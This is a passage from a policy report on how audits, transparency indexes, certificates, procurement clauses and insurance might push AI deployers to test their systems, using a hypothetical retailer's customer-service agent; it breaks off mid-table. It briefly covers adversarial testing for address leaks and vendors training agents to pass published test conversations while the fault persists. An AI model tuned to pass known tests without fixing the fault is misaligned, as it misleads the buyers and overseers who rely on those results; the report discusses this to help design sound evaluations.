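The gap between the named companies and the other two suggests that it did, but the comparison is weak because it covers only five companies, which were not assigned at random. The original audit covered large vendors with accessible products. The follow-up added Amazon because police were using its product, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades. Kairos therefore knew about the problem without having been named, so it is a poor proxy for a company that had never heard of the audit.

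Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017 either, so the published figures don't show whether they improved without being named. If Amazon's error rate on darker-skinned women had been 49% then, it would have fallen by as much as IBM's. It could equally have stayed the same.

Even if the audit caused the improvement, publicity may not have been the reason. The companies appeared in the press, but they also received a private notice, knew that publication was coming and saw their competitors in the same table. If the 66 days run from the private notice, IBM released its new version two weeks after the newspaper report, so it may well have started work before the results were public.

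The improvement was also narrow. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition programs on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones. To widen its training data, IBM collected faces from photographs on Flickr without the users' consent. A tester who names a company should check how the company fixed the problem.

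### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurants

Economists have studied public grades for much longer than AI researchers have, and one of their best-known results shows how easily such evidence can mislead. In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants letter grades for hygiene to display to customers. In 2003 Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that hygiene scores had risen, diners had moved towards cleaner restaurants, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness had fallen by about 20%.

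The 20% estimate comes from comparing the change in Los Angeles with the change in the rest of California over the same years. A second comparison uses admissions for other digestive disorders, which hygiene grades should not affect. This design removes trends that Los Angeles shares with the rest of the state, but it fails if something else affects foodborne illness admissions only in Los Angeles at the same time.

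Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, argue that something other than restaurant grading reduced foodborne illness in Los Angeles. They extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that a large salmonella outbreak in Southern California had peaked in 1994, so illness was already falling across the region before any restaurant posted a grade. Admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 17% in Los Angeles after grading began, and by the same amount in the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading.

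Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply under the same title, accept part of this. Their new analysis still finds a pronounced decline in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but the decline is not significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the effects of grading may have spilled over into neighbouring counties. A rejoinder, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, objects that their data still start in 1995, after the outbreak's peak, and that adding two earlier years leaves no evidence of an effect.

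The critics have the better case on illness, since an outbreak explains why counties without grades improved just as much. But the critics did not re-examine the findings on hygiene scores and diners' choices, so grades may well have changed how restaurants and customers behaved. The share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% when grading began to 83% by 2003, although there is some evidence that inspectors became more lenient. Meanwhile, nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide had adopted grading, and Ho and colleagues found that officials or commentators cited the illness result in 61% of the debates they identified.

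The restaurant-grade study used years of hospital records and compared Los Angeles with the rest of the state, yet nearly 15 years passed before anyone challenged its finding. Gender Shades had less evidence, from only two test dates and five companies. Even if the restaurant finding were solid, it would not transfer directly to a consumer group's report on chatbots, because government inspectors issued the grades and diners could see them when choosing where to eat.

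A group planning an uninvited audit could, without much extra work, get better evidence on whether naming vendors leads them to improve. With 20 vendors, it could test and notify all of them, publish the names of ten chosen at random, test all 20 again after six months and then publish the rest. Customers of the other ten would go six months without a warning, which is hard to defend if the fault is dangerous. The group should also count incidents where it can, because a better test score may not mean fewer injuries.

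### Scoring AI companies year after year

A single audit may put less pressure on companies once press coverage ends, and a regular index is meant to keep that pressure up. The longest-running index for AI companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers have published three times. It checks whether developers disclose 100 kinds of information, such as how much computing power they used or whether outsiders tested the model for risks, and gives one point for each. When the first edition appeared, Rishi Bommasani, one of its creators, said he hoped the comparison would motivate companies to improve, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

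| Edition | Developers scored | Average score | Top score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents, which the team searched |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from 7 companies, and the team's own search for the other 6 |

All eight developers in both of the first two editions improved, by 19 points on average. Part of the rise came from the new method, which let companies submit information that had never been public. But the team published those submissions, so disclosure did increase. Some of the information was easy to provide. For example, several companies gained points by clarifying that they did not use human labour to create training data.

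Most scores fell in the next edition. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports drops of 37 points for Mistral, 29 for Meta, 14 for OpenAI, 6 for Google, 5 for Anthropic and 2 for Amazon. AI21 Labs, which had climbed from 25 to 75, fell to 66. Only IBM and Writer raised their scores. Meta and OpenAI had led the six companies that appear in all three editions, and they are now at the bottom of that group.

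The average fell partly because the 2025 team replaced the indicators, raised the standard for several of them, and added four developers that scored between 14 and 32. Without those four, the average would have been about 49. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, published its computing, energy and carbon figures in 2024 but not in 2025.

The share of contacted developers that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues think these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a very high one. If so, the index pushes the worst performers to improve but has little effect on companies once they reach the middle.

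The index measures how much a company discloses. As Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) points out, a model can perform well while its maker publishes little, and vice versa. A developer could earn a point for publishing an evaluation in which its model did badly. The index also covers only developers, so a retailer's agent could leak addresses without affecting any score.

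The Future of Life Institute, an American think tank, tries to grade AI companies on safety. Its panel of seven researchers and governance experts grades them in six categories, using public data and whatever the companies provide. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* describes the July 2026 edition, in which Anthropic got the highest grade of the nine companies, a C+. Four companies did not answer the institute's survey. One of them, Mistral, came last and said the framework does not suit the way it develops models.

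WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the evaluators found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier safety commitments. Meta still rose two places in the index, to fourth. A company's rank can improve while its practice gets worse if its competitors decline more, so anyone using an index to judge a campaign should track the individual items, not the rank.

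### Systems that outsiders cannot reach

Many deployers run AI where no outsider can see it. Of the 17 applications in Singapore's pilot, 12 served the organisation's own staff, so an uninvited tester could have reached five at most. Outsiders also can't see a hospital's sepsis scores or an employer's ranking of applicants. They could send an employer pairs of applications that differ only in the name and compare the replies, but that would test the employer's whole decision, including the human part, and waste recruiters' time. Unless a law makes the employer publish an audit, the practical options are to test the vendor's product, if the vendor sells access, or to find a deployer willing to cooperate.

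Companies can also train their systems to pass a published test. If the consumer group publishes all 300 of its conversations, a vendor can teach its agent to refuse those 300 and change nothing else. So the group should publish perhaps 100 as examples and keep 200 private. Suppose an agent leaked in 6% of both sets at first. If it later leaks in none of the published conversations and 5% of the private ones, the vendor has fixed the examples but not the underlying fault. The group will still need new conversations after a few rounds, because the vendor can log every attempt. The scores that developers report for their own models may be unreliable for the same reason. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with the tests it uses.

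### Legal protection for outside testers

Terms of service often forbid attempts to make a system misbehave. A company that notices a tester can close the account, which ends the audit, or threaten to sue. Laws against hacking are another risk. In the United States the main one is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers some kinds of unauthorised access to computers. Using only its own two accounts makes the consumer group's testing look much less like theft, but the group should still ask a lawyer before its first conversation with the system, because whether the testing is legal depends on the country and on exactly what the testers do.

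*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that AI companies make two voluntary promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would protect good-faith research in the public interest from legal action, as long as the researchers follow established practice for reporting security flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close researchers' accounts for doing that research. The most important condition is that the company must not be the only judge of good faith, because it could then withdraw the protection from researchers whose results it disliked. Meta and Anthropic were the only judges under their policies at the time.

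Companies have fair reasons to want limits on uninvited testing. A researcher checking whether a system will reveal someone's address sends almost the same messages as a stalker looking for it, and a stalker who gets caught can claim to be a researcher. A careless test can expose real customers, and a published method can help criminals before anyone has fixed the fault. These are good reasons to require testers to use their own accounts, stop once they have proved a leak, and withhold working attacks until the company has had time to respond. They are weak reasons to let the company decide whether the results can be published. An independent body could confirm in advance that a project meets the rules, which would deal with false claims of being a researcher without giving the company a veto.

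The proposal does not fully protect people who test deployers' systems. The retailer's agent involves three companies, and a promise from the model company does not bind the vendor or the shop. The consumer group would need protection from all three, and a household-goods retailer has probably never considered offering it. A campaigner could offer shops a one-page policy that gives an address for reporting faults, lists the permitted methods and promises not to sue people who keep to them. Adopting it would take a shop little money or effort, so a refusal might indicate that the shop does not want outsiders testing its agent.

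The 2025 transparency index has indicators for such policies. They cover whether a developer gives outsiders a clear way to report flaws, pays rewards for finding them, and states its policy on legal action against good-faith evaluators.

### When to keep the result private

When to publish the details depends mainly on whether they would help someone exploit the fault. Gender Shades could safely publish them because nobody could do much harm by knowing that a product misclassifies darker-skinned women. But if pasting one paragraph makes a retailer's AI agent reveal any customer's address, publishing that paragraph before the fault is fixed would put customers in danger. The group should report such a fault privately and withhold the details until the repair, publishing only a general warning if customers need one in the meantime.

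Private notice is also better when the evidence is weak. A single leak could be a quirk that the tester cannot reproduce, and a wrong accusation would damage both the shop and the tester's credibility. Private notice is also better for a small shop that responds quickly and has no control over the product. Naming the shop would punish the company least able to prevent the fault, when it is the vendor that needs to act.

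A tester may also prefer to keep results private in order to gain access. A hospital might let someone examine the sepsis score, which outsiders cannot test uninvited, if it trusts that person to keep early results confidential. But then, as in Singapore's pilot, the public never learns what the tester found.

Private notice without a deadline gives the company little reason to hurry, and other shops with the same agent learn nothing. The first letter should therefore include a publication date. Gender Shades allowed 52 days, which is a reasonable starting point for a fault that outsiders cannot exploit. When outsiders can exploit the fault, the group might agree to a later date if the vendor shows it is working on a repair. If the vendor doesn't reply, the group can publish on time and leave out the instructions for the attack.

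## Getting customers to require evidence of safety

A customer who refuses to sign a contract without seeing test results is harder for a deployer to ignore than a letter from a consumer group. Customers can also ask about systems that outsiders can't access, and they don't have to find a fault before asking.

### How a requirement travels

The household-goods retailer buys its customer-service agent from a vendor and sells office supplies to companies whose staff use that agent. The retailer can therefore ask the vendor for evidence of safety, or those companies can ask the retailer for it. Asking the vendor takes little effort, but the retailer will only do it if it wants the evidence. A request from customers can work even if the retailer doesn't care about safety, because the request raises B, the gain from having tested.

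Suppose each corporate customer brings the retailer $5,000 of profit a year. The test still costs $60,000 and saves $24,000, so B has to exceed $36,000. If seven customers would leave without seeing a test, the retailer would lose $35,000 and still decline, but an eighth would raise the loss to $40,000 and make the test worth running. A campaigner who has persuaded three or four buyers may therefore see no effect, and might do better to approach one very large buyer.

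A retailer that needs evidence of safety will ask its vendor, which may need some of the answers from the model company. If 200 shops each send the vendor their own questionnaire once a year, and each questionnaire takes ten hours of staff time at $75 an hour, the vendor spends $150,000 a year on answers. If three quarters of the shops accepted a $50,000 certificate instead, the total would fall to $87,500. Suppliers that face many requests like to use certificates for this reason. But a certificate that suits 200 shops can't cover one shop's refund rules, and the vendor has a reason to pick the certificate that is easiest to get among those its customers will accept.

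### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The certificate a vendor is most likely to offer is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. According to OECD's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system (ISO/IEC 42001)* (2026), it sets requirements for AI management systems in organisations that provide or use AI. A management system consists of the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and corrections an organisation uses to run its work. A certifier checks that the vendor has such a system and follows it.

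A vendor could have a good procedure for recording and correcting address leaks, and follow it every time, while its agent still leaks addresses. The certificate makes it more likely that somebody at the vendor is responsible for the problem. It doesn't give the retailer a failure rate. (AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents linked to insurance, does involve tests of the agent itself.)

The ISO certificate of Auditdata (2026), a Danish software company, covers the company's use of AI in developing software, in consulting and in its internal work. Under its terms, the certificate may not be used to label products, processes or services. A buyer who saw only the ISO logo might assume that somebody had tested the company's products.

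A certificate can also cover the wrong company. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, holds one for four AI services, including Bedrock, through which other firms rent language models. Its first follow-up audit, in November 2025, produced no findings. If the retailer's vendor built the agent on Bedrock, that certificate covers how Amazon manages Bedrock but not what the vendor built with it.

A buyer can at least check that a certificate is genuine by searching the International Accreditation Forum's database of accredited certificates, which companies can connect to their purchasing software, according to IAF (2025). The certifier's standing matters too, because the supplier chooses and pays the certifier. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, as ISO explains. Accredited certifiers are still scarce in some places. For example,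 the accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand had approved only four by September 2026, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation*.

There is no reliable count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. NovelVista, a training company, repeats an industry estimate of about 350 certified organisations by mid-2026 and notes that ISO keeps no official total. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, puts the number at fewer than 500 in early 2026. Both firms benefit if readers think they can still be early adopters, but both figures put uptake in the hundreds.

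### The Joint Commission's certificate for hospitals

American hospitals have had their own AI certificate since June 2026. It comes from the Joint Commission, a non-profit that accredits most US health systems. In TechTarget's *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification*, Joel Klein, chief digital officer of the New Jersey hospital group Hackensack Meridian Health, points out that the federal government relies on the Commission's accreditation of hospitals when it admits them to Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Few hospitals could afford to lose their place in Medicare.

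The AI certificate is voluntary and separate from accreditation. Joint Commission (2026) lists five areas: governance; data management; reducing risk and bias; monitoring and validating safety and performance; and transparency, education and training. The certificate applies to the organisation, not to any AI product. Hospitals without Joint Commission accreditation can also apply, as Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports. The price depends on the organisation's type and size, according to Healthcare Dive.

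The Joint Commission developed the certificate with the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit group founded by clinicians. When they announced their partnership, the two aimed to spread good practice to over 80% of US healthcare organisations and programmes (Joint Commission, 2025). Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists the eight elements of the coalition's guidance for hospitals that want the certificate. One is the management of third parties, so a hospital that follows the guidance will have questions for its vendors. An accreditor can therefore prompt requests that patients would not think to make.

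Hackensack Meridian became the first certified system in late July 2026. The Joint Commission chose which staff to interview and which tools to look at from the group's inventory. Its surveyor examined how the group evaluated the tools and scored their risks. The process took three weeks, but Healthcare Dive reports that the group had already used its own framework for governing AI for four years.

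That timing suggests the certificate mostly recognised existing practice. The entry rules also suggest this, because an applicant must already have processes for responsible use of AI. Klein told TechTarget that his group applied because it was proud of its process and wanted to see whether it met the Joint Commission's standards. He did not mention pressure from a customer.

There is also some evidence of change. Biz New Orleans' *BENZAIT Powers Nation’s 1st Healthcare AI Certification* describes how the consulting firm BENZAIT prepared a client for the review. The article does not name the client, but it was the first certified system, so it was evidently Hackensack Meridian. The preparation added rules on what to tell patients about AI, how to monitor tools after launch and how to report safety problems. It also added a separate review process for AI agents. If the review prompted these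 additions, it did some good before the client was certified.

BENZAIT was paid for this work and is about to sell AI governance software, so it has a reason to make the changes sound substantial. New rules are only a first step, and neither BENZAIT's account nor Klein's includes a tool that the hospitals repaired or withdrew because of the review. The first applicant was probably among the best prepared, and later ones may have more to change. The Joint Commission could find out by asking each applicant which procedures and tools it changed in the year before its review.

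The certificate may matter more if it stops being voluntary. National Law Review predicts that the guidance behind it will inform future accreditation. A hospital loses little by ignoring a voluntary certificate, but failing an AI requirement in its accreditation could put its Medicare income at risk. For now, patients can't assume that anyone has tested the chatbot on a certified hospital's website.

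### What happened with older standards

The standards for quality management (ISO 9001) and environmental management (ISO 14001) have a much longer record. Like ISO/IEC 42001, both certify an organisation's management system, not a product. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) reports 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001 and 676,232 for ISO 14001.

Customer pressure seems to have helped ISO management standards spread. Charles Corbett (2006) used a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries to test a common account, in which European firms certified early and then asked their foreign suppliers to do the same, and found that the pattern among exporters was consistent with it. The best-known push for ISO 14001 came from Ford and General Motors, which told their suppliers in 1999 to get certified within a few years.

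Customers were only one reason for adopting standards. CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025* reports that quality and safety were the main reasons in a 2025 survey of 861 users of standards, with regulation and supplier requirements among the others. The survey covers standards of every kind, and its respondents probably like standards more than most people do.

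Yearly totals are a poor way to measure this spread. Global STD gives a 2023 total of 837,978 for ISO 9001, so the number apparently grew by 76% in one year. It is far more likely that more certifiers reported their figures. Mesopartner, a consultancy, says that important certification bodies take part in only some years. Counts of AI certificates will have the same problem.

It is harder to tell whether certification makes firms behave better, because careful firms are more likely to seek a certificate. Suppose half of all firms are careful and have a 2% chance of an incident each year, and the rest have a 10% chance. If only the careful firms get certified, they will have 80% fewer incidents on average than uncertified firms, even if certification prevents none.

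David Levine and Michael Toffel (2010) tried to correct for this in a study of nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching firms that adopted ISO 9001 with similar firms that had not. The adopters grew faster and were more likely to survive. They also became more likely to report no injuries that led to compensation claims, but their total injury costs did not change. Matching accounts for differences that appear in the data, such as size and industry, but not for a manager who cares about quality and would have improved the firm anyway.

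Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. They statistically modeled which facilities join ISO 14001 so they could separate the effect of joining from the choice to join. Certified facilities complied better with the act. This is encouraging for AI certificates, but regulators were already inspecting these facilities and could punish violations, whereas nobody inspects most retailers' agents.

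The customer's behaviour after the purchase also seems to matter. Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor (2006) surveyed firms in China that held ISO 9000 certificates and found that they followed the standard more closely when their customers monitored them and were likely to punish lapses. A buyer who accepts a certificate and never follows up should therefore expect weaker compliance.

### Cyber Essentials

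The British government's Cyber Essentials scheme, launched in 2014, is closer to a product test than the ISO standards because it requires five specific protections on a firm's computers, such as firewalls and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, the firm fills in a questionnaire, which an assessor reviews. For Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also tests the firm's systems. Since October 2014, the government has required a certificate from suppliers on some contracts that involve personal or sensitive information.

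Most firms never bid for such contracts, and uptake has stayed low. In the government's 2024 survey of security breaches, about 12% of businesses had heard of the scheme and about 3% said they followed it. After ten years, the rule for government suppliers had evidently not led many other firms to adopt the scheme.

Two very different kinds of study provide evidence that the protections work. In one, researchers at Lancaster University took 200 known security weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet and worked out what would happen on small firms' networks with and without the five protections. The protections fully or partly dealt with nearly all the weaknesses. This design avoids the problem of careful firms choosing to be certified, but it assumes each firm set up its protections properly.

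The government also says that organisations with the protections make 92% fewer insurance claims. Claims reflect real incidents, but firms that choose to get certified probably have better security in other ways too, so the figure doesn't isolate the scheme's own effect. A fairer test would compare firms that certified only because a new contract rule required it with similar firms just outside the rule. A large buyer of AI could set this up by introducing its requirement for some contracts a year earlier than for others.

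### What governments ask for when they buy AI

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for US federal agencies, put a new clause for language-model systems into effect on 19 October 2026. It applies when the model is a material feature of the product and government data goes into or comes out of it. The clause mainly protects data, but much of it would help a buyer worried about safety. According to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) and FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the contractor has to report the following events.

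| Event | Deadline for telling the government |
|---|---|
| A material change, such as adding or replacing a language model | 30 days beforehand |
| The model company announces that it will withdraw a model | 5 business days after the announcement |
| A material change that weakens safety guardrails, increases bias or degrades performance | 7 days |
| The contractor learns that it has materially broken the clause | 72 hours |
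| An incident affecting government data | 72 hours, then daily updates |

The contractor must meet these deadlines even when another company controls the model. It then has to get the information from that company, which passes the requirement up the supply chain.

The government may also run its own automated assessments for bias, truthfulness and safety, and may suspend the system at any time. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause overrides conflicting terms of service, so a contractor could not rely on standard terms that forbid testing. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the system must also give the government a summary of the steps it records, such as searches and actions. That would help testers, since four of the 17 applications in Singapore's pilot had no detailed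 record of such steps.

But a right to test produces evidence only if an agency uses it. Contractors can show that they comply through statements from their subcontractors and records of their own checks, and an agency that accepts these without testing is relying on the companies' word. The clause also allows assessments for "unsolicited ideological content". In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, says different people could take this to mean very different things. An official could use such a vague test to punish a vendor for its politics. Buyers can avoid this by writing down what counts as a failure before they test.

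Suppliers resisted some terms even from a buyer this large. The first draft, in March 2026, banned AI components from outside the United States. GSA dropped the ban after industry objected, and the final version also exempts products in which the language model is incidental, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). A company selling help-desk software with a chatbot might well argue that the chatbot is incidental.

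In March 2026, a California executive order told state agencies to write criteria under which AI vendors must "attest to and explain" their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. Mondaq's *Executive Order N-5-26* describes the order as an attempt to use the state's purchasing power to shape the market. An explanation is easier to check than a bare signature, but a vendor can write one without running any tests. The state may later be able to ask for more than an explanation, because it passed a law in September to certify independent organisations that review AI systems, according to State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

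### A specimen clause for the retailer's agent

The retailer can use a clause to ask for test results on the system it is buying. The version below uses two of GSA's deadlines. The other numbers are illustrative, and a lawyer should adapt the wording.

1. **Version.** The Vendor will give the Retailer a test report that identifies the agent's version, the language model and its version, the instructions in force and every connected tool.
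2. **Intended use.** The report will cover an agent that answers the Retailer's customers in writing, looks up orders, changes delivery addresses and issues refunds of up to $100 under the Retailer's returns policy.
3. **Tests and thresholds.** The Vendor will run conversations that the Retailer has approved. In 300 attempts to obtain another customer's address, the agent must disclose none. In 100 questions about returns, it must state the policy correctly at least 97 times. In 100 reports of a dangerous product, it must tell the customer to stop using the product and pass the conversation to a person at least 99 times. The report will include all the transcripts.
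4. **Date.** The Vendor will complete the tests no more than 30 days before launch and repeat them every six months.
5. **Right to retest.** The Retailer, or a tester it appoints, may test a copy of the agent connected to dummy orders up to four times a year, using conversations the Vendor has not seen. The Vendor will supply the copy within five working days and will not restrict the tester's account.
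6. **Changes and incidents.** The Vendor will give 30 days' notice before it replaces the model or adds a tool, and will repeat the tests before the change goes live. If the model company forces a faster change, the Vendor will tell the Retailer within two working days. It will report any disclosure of a customer's data within 72 hours of discovery. The Retailer may switch the agent off, without paying for it, until it passes.

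Leaving out any one of these items lets the vendor keep to the contract while telling the retailer little.

| Missing item | What the vendor could then supply |
|---|---|
| Version | A good report on an older agent that used a different model |
| Intended use | Results for an agent that gives opening hours and cannot look up orders |
| Tests and thresholds | A statement that the agent has "undergone safety testing", or a full report of a test it failed |
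| Date | A two-year-old pass |
| Right to retest | A perfect score on conversations the vendor had already trained the agent to handle |
| Changes and incidents | An accurate report on an agent that the vendor replaces a week later |

The thresholds are most worth arguing about. A vendor may reasonably object to promising no leaks in 300 attempts, since an agent that leaks once in 1,000 attempts would fail that test about a quarter of the time. The retailer could allow a second run of 300 after one leak if the vendor explains the leak and fixes it. It should not accept "industry standard" as a threshold, because no such standard exists.

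The retailer's corporate customers could ask for the same report. They would need less of it, perhaps the version, the date, the results and a promise to pass on news of incidents.

### Buyers too small to insist

A small shop that sends this clause to its vendor will probably get the standard terms back. Hackensack Meridian, with 18 hospitals, can negotiate agreements that stop vendors from using patient data for their own benefit. Independent hospitals have much less bargaining power, which may be one reason they test less.

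Suppose the vendor's 200 shops each pay it $6,000 a year. Each shop then provides 0.5% of the vendor's income. A trade association negotiating for 40 shops represents 20%, so the vendor would be more reluctant to refuse its request for safety evidence. The association can also charge all its members for a shared test, so that no shop waits for the others to pay. Each shop should still add a few questions to the test about its own returns policy. The association should get advice on competition law before its members discuss prices.

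Federal agencies already buy in a similar way. GSA negotiates shared supply contracts that many agencies use, and MeriTalk reports that GSA will add the new clause to these contracts through mass modifications. A small agency then gets the notice periods and the right to test without negotiating for them. Public bodies in Europe can copy the model clauses for buying AI that a European Commission network published in 2025, though these are voluntary and a vendor can refuse them.

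A shop with no association to join can look for a vendor that also supplies the government or a large chain, and ask for the same report and 30 days' notice. The vendor has already done the work, so it loses little by agreeing. A monthly contract also helps, because the shop can leave after a bad update. The shop can also test the agent itself. Trying 20 times to get it to reveal a second account's address takes an afternoon, and has about an 88% chance of exposing an agent that leaks in one attempt out of ten.

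## Using insurance to create a reason to test

Business contracts often require a supplier to carry insurance. An insurer that agrees to pay for the harm an AI agent does wants to know how likely that harm is. It can ask for test results before it sells a policy, charge less when the results are good, or refuse to cover an agent that nobody has tested.

Adverse selection and moral hazard give insurers a reason to examine their customers closely. Adverse selection means that the riskiest customers are the keenest to buy insurance. As in Akerlof's used-car problem, where buyers can't tell good cars from bad, an insurer that can't tell careful firms from careless ones has to charge everyone an average price. That drives away some of the careful firms and pushes the price up further. A good test would let the insurer charge each group its own price. Moral hazard means that insured firms take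 less care because somebody else will pay for the damage.

### Why a discount does not pay for the test

The example of the household-goods retailer shows how much an insurer can achieve through price. All the numbers are invented. As before, a $60,000 test prevents $80,000 of harm a year, of which the retailer would have borne $24,000. The retailer now buys a policy for $50,000 a year. An incident would cost it $1.2 million, and the policy pays $800,000 of that. With a 5% chance of an incident each year, the insurer expects to pay out $40,000 a year, which leaves $10,000 for expenses and profit.

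The policy weakens the retailer's reason to test. The retailer now bears only $400,000 of each incident, so the test saves it $8,000 a year instead of $24,000. A 10% premium discount for firms that test would save the retailer another $5,000, but it still won't spend $60,000 to save $13,000.

A larger discount would not solve the problem. The test reduces the insurer's expected payments by 40%, or $16,000, so the insurer would lose money on a discount bigger than that. Even if the insurer passed on all $16,000, the retailer would gain $24,000 in total, the same amount the test was worth to it before it had insurance. The insurer pays only for the retailer's share of the harm, so its prices cannot reflect the harm that falls on the retailer's customers.

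Insurers can create a stronger reason to test by refusing to cover untested agents. Suppose a large corporate customer brings the retailer $100,000 of profit a year, its contract requires the retailer to insure the agent, and no insurer will do that without a test. The test and the policy cost $110,000, but together they reduce the losses the retailer expects to bear itself from $60,000 a year to $12,000, so the net cost is $62,000. The retailer tests because keeping the contract is worth more than that.

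If one insurer sells the same policy based on a two-page questionnaire, the retailer keeps the contract and skips the test. Access to cover is therefore likely to matter more than its price, but only while insurers keep requiring the test.

Insurance can also make a deployer more afraid of what a test may find. A retailer that learns of an address leak may have to disclose it when it renews its policy. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that an insurer could sometimes deny executives liability cover over a safety issue their company had reported internally, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. An insurer that wants honest tests should promise in the policy not to refuse a claim because of a fault the customer disclosed and repaired.

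### What business insurance covered in 2026

Most business insurance policies were written before AI agents existed and do not mention them. Insurers call this cover "silent" because the policy neither explicitly covers AI losses nor excludes them. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is silent, according to Hindustan Times. A retailer with silent cover can show a customer an insurance certificate without having tested its AI.

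Insurers have begun to close that gap. In January 2026, Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording that most American commercial insurers use, published three optional exclusions for general liability policies. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains them. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury (such as defamation) arising from generative AI. CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy that covers products and completed work. If the retailer's agent tells a customer that a smoking heater is safe and the customer gets burned, CG 40 47 would exclude the claim, but CG 40 48 would not.

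Some insurers have written their own exclusions. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* quotes an "absolute" exclusion from Berkley that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity". Hamilton Select excludes professional liability claims that in any way involve the insured's use of generative AI. According to *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a guide for policyholders by the law firm Fenwick, absolute exclusions have appeared mainly in policies that protect directors or cover claims by employees. Cyber policies remain the most stable source of cover, which matters to a retailer worried about leaked addresses. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes other insurers that keep AI in the policy but add special conditions or a sublimit, which is a lower cap on payments for one kind of loss.

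Nobody has published a count of how many policies contain these exclusions. Many leading insurers have filed to adopt Verisk's forms, but filing only gives an insurer the option to use them. AIG, for example, told a regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. A September press release, Haven Safety AI's *New 2026 Insurance Exclusions and First-of-Its-Kind Federal Ruling Raise the Stakes* (2026), claims that several major carriers have moved to attach the forms at renewal. It names none of them, and Haven sells software for safety investigations, so it benefits if customers are worried. Exclusions are spreading, but most deployers probably still have some silent cover.

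An exclusion puts the loss back on the retailer, which raises the value of the test from $8,000 to $24,000. That is still well below the test's price, so an exclusion alone does not make testing worthwhile. Firms have a much stronger reason to test if their insurer offers to remove the exclusion in return for good results and their customers insist that they have cover.

### Whether insurers ask for tests

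A few insurers sell policies written for AI. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. Insurers often base such policies on simulations of how likely the system is to make mistakes, which Hindustan Times calls a de facto audit. These policies therefore lead to testing, much as supporters of the approach hope. But Fenwick describes AI-specific cover as being at an early stage and not yet widely adopted.

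Insurers that sell ordinary business policies ask for much less. In *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, Andrews's report for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Panos Leledakis of the IFA Academy says insurers are considering whether a firm has AI policies, how it controls data and whether it trains its staff. He calls the use of AI governance in underwriting "directional rather than formalized" and could not confirm that it is a standard or decisive criterion. The household-goods retailer could satisfy insurers on all three points without ever testing its agent.

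A campaigner can ask a deployer's broker whether any of the deployer's policies exclude or cap AI losses. If any do, the campaigner can ask whether any insurer would remove that restriction in return for a test report, and what the report would have to contain.

### The AIUC-1 standard

The most developed attempt to tie insurance to testing comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up co-founded by Rune Kvist, who used to work at Anthropic. When it launched in July 2025, the company planned to offer a standard for AI agents, audits against it, and insurance priced by how safe the agent proves to be (Fortune, 2025).

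The standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 requirements in six areas. The descriptions below follow *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) by Schellman, the first firm authorised to audit against the standard. The examples apply the requirements to the retailer.

| Area | What AIUC-1 looks for | A failure at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
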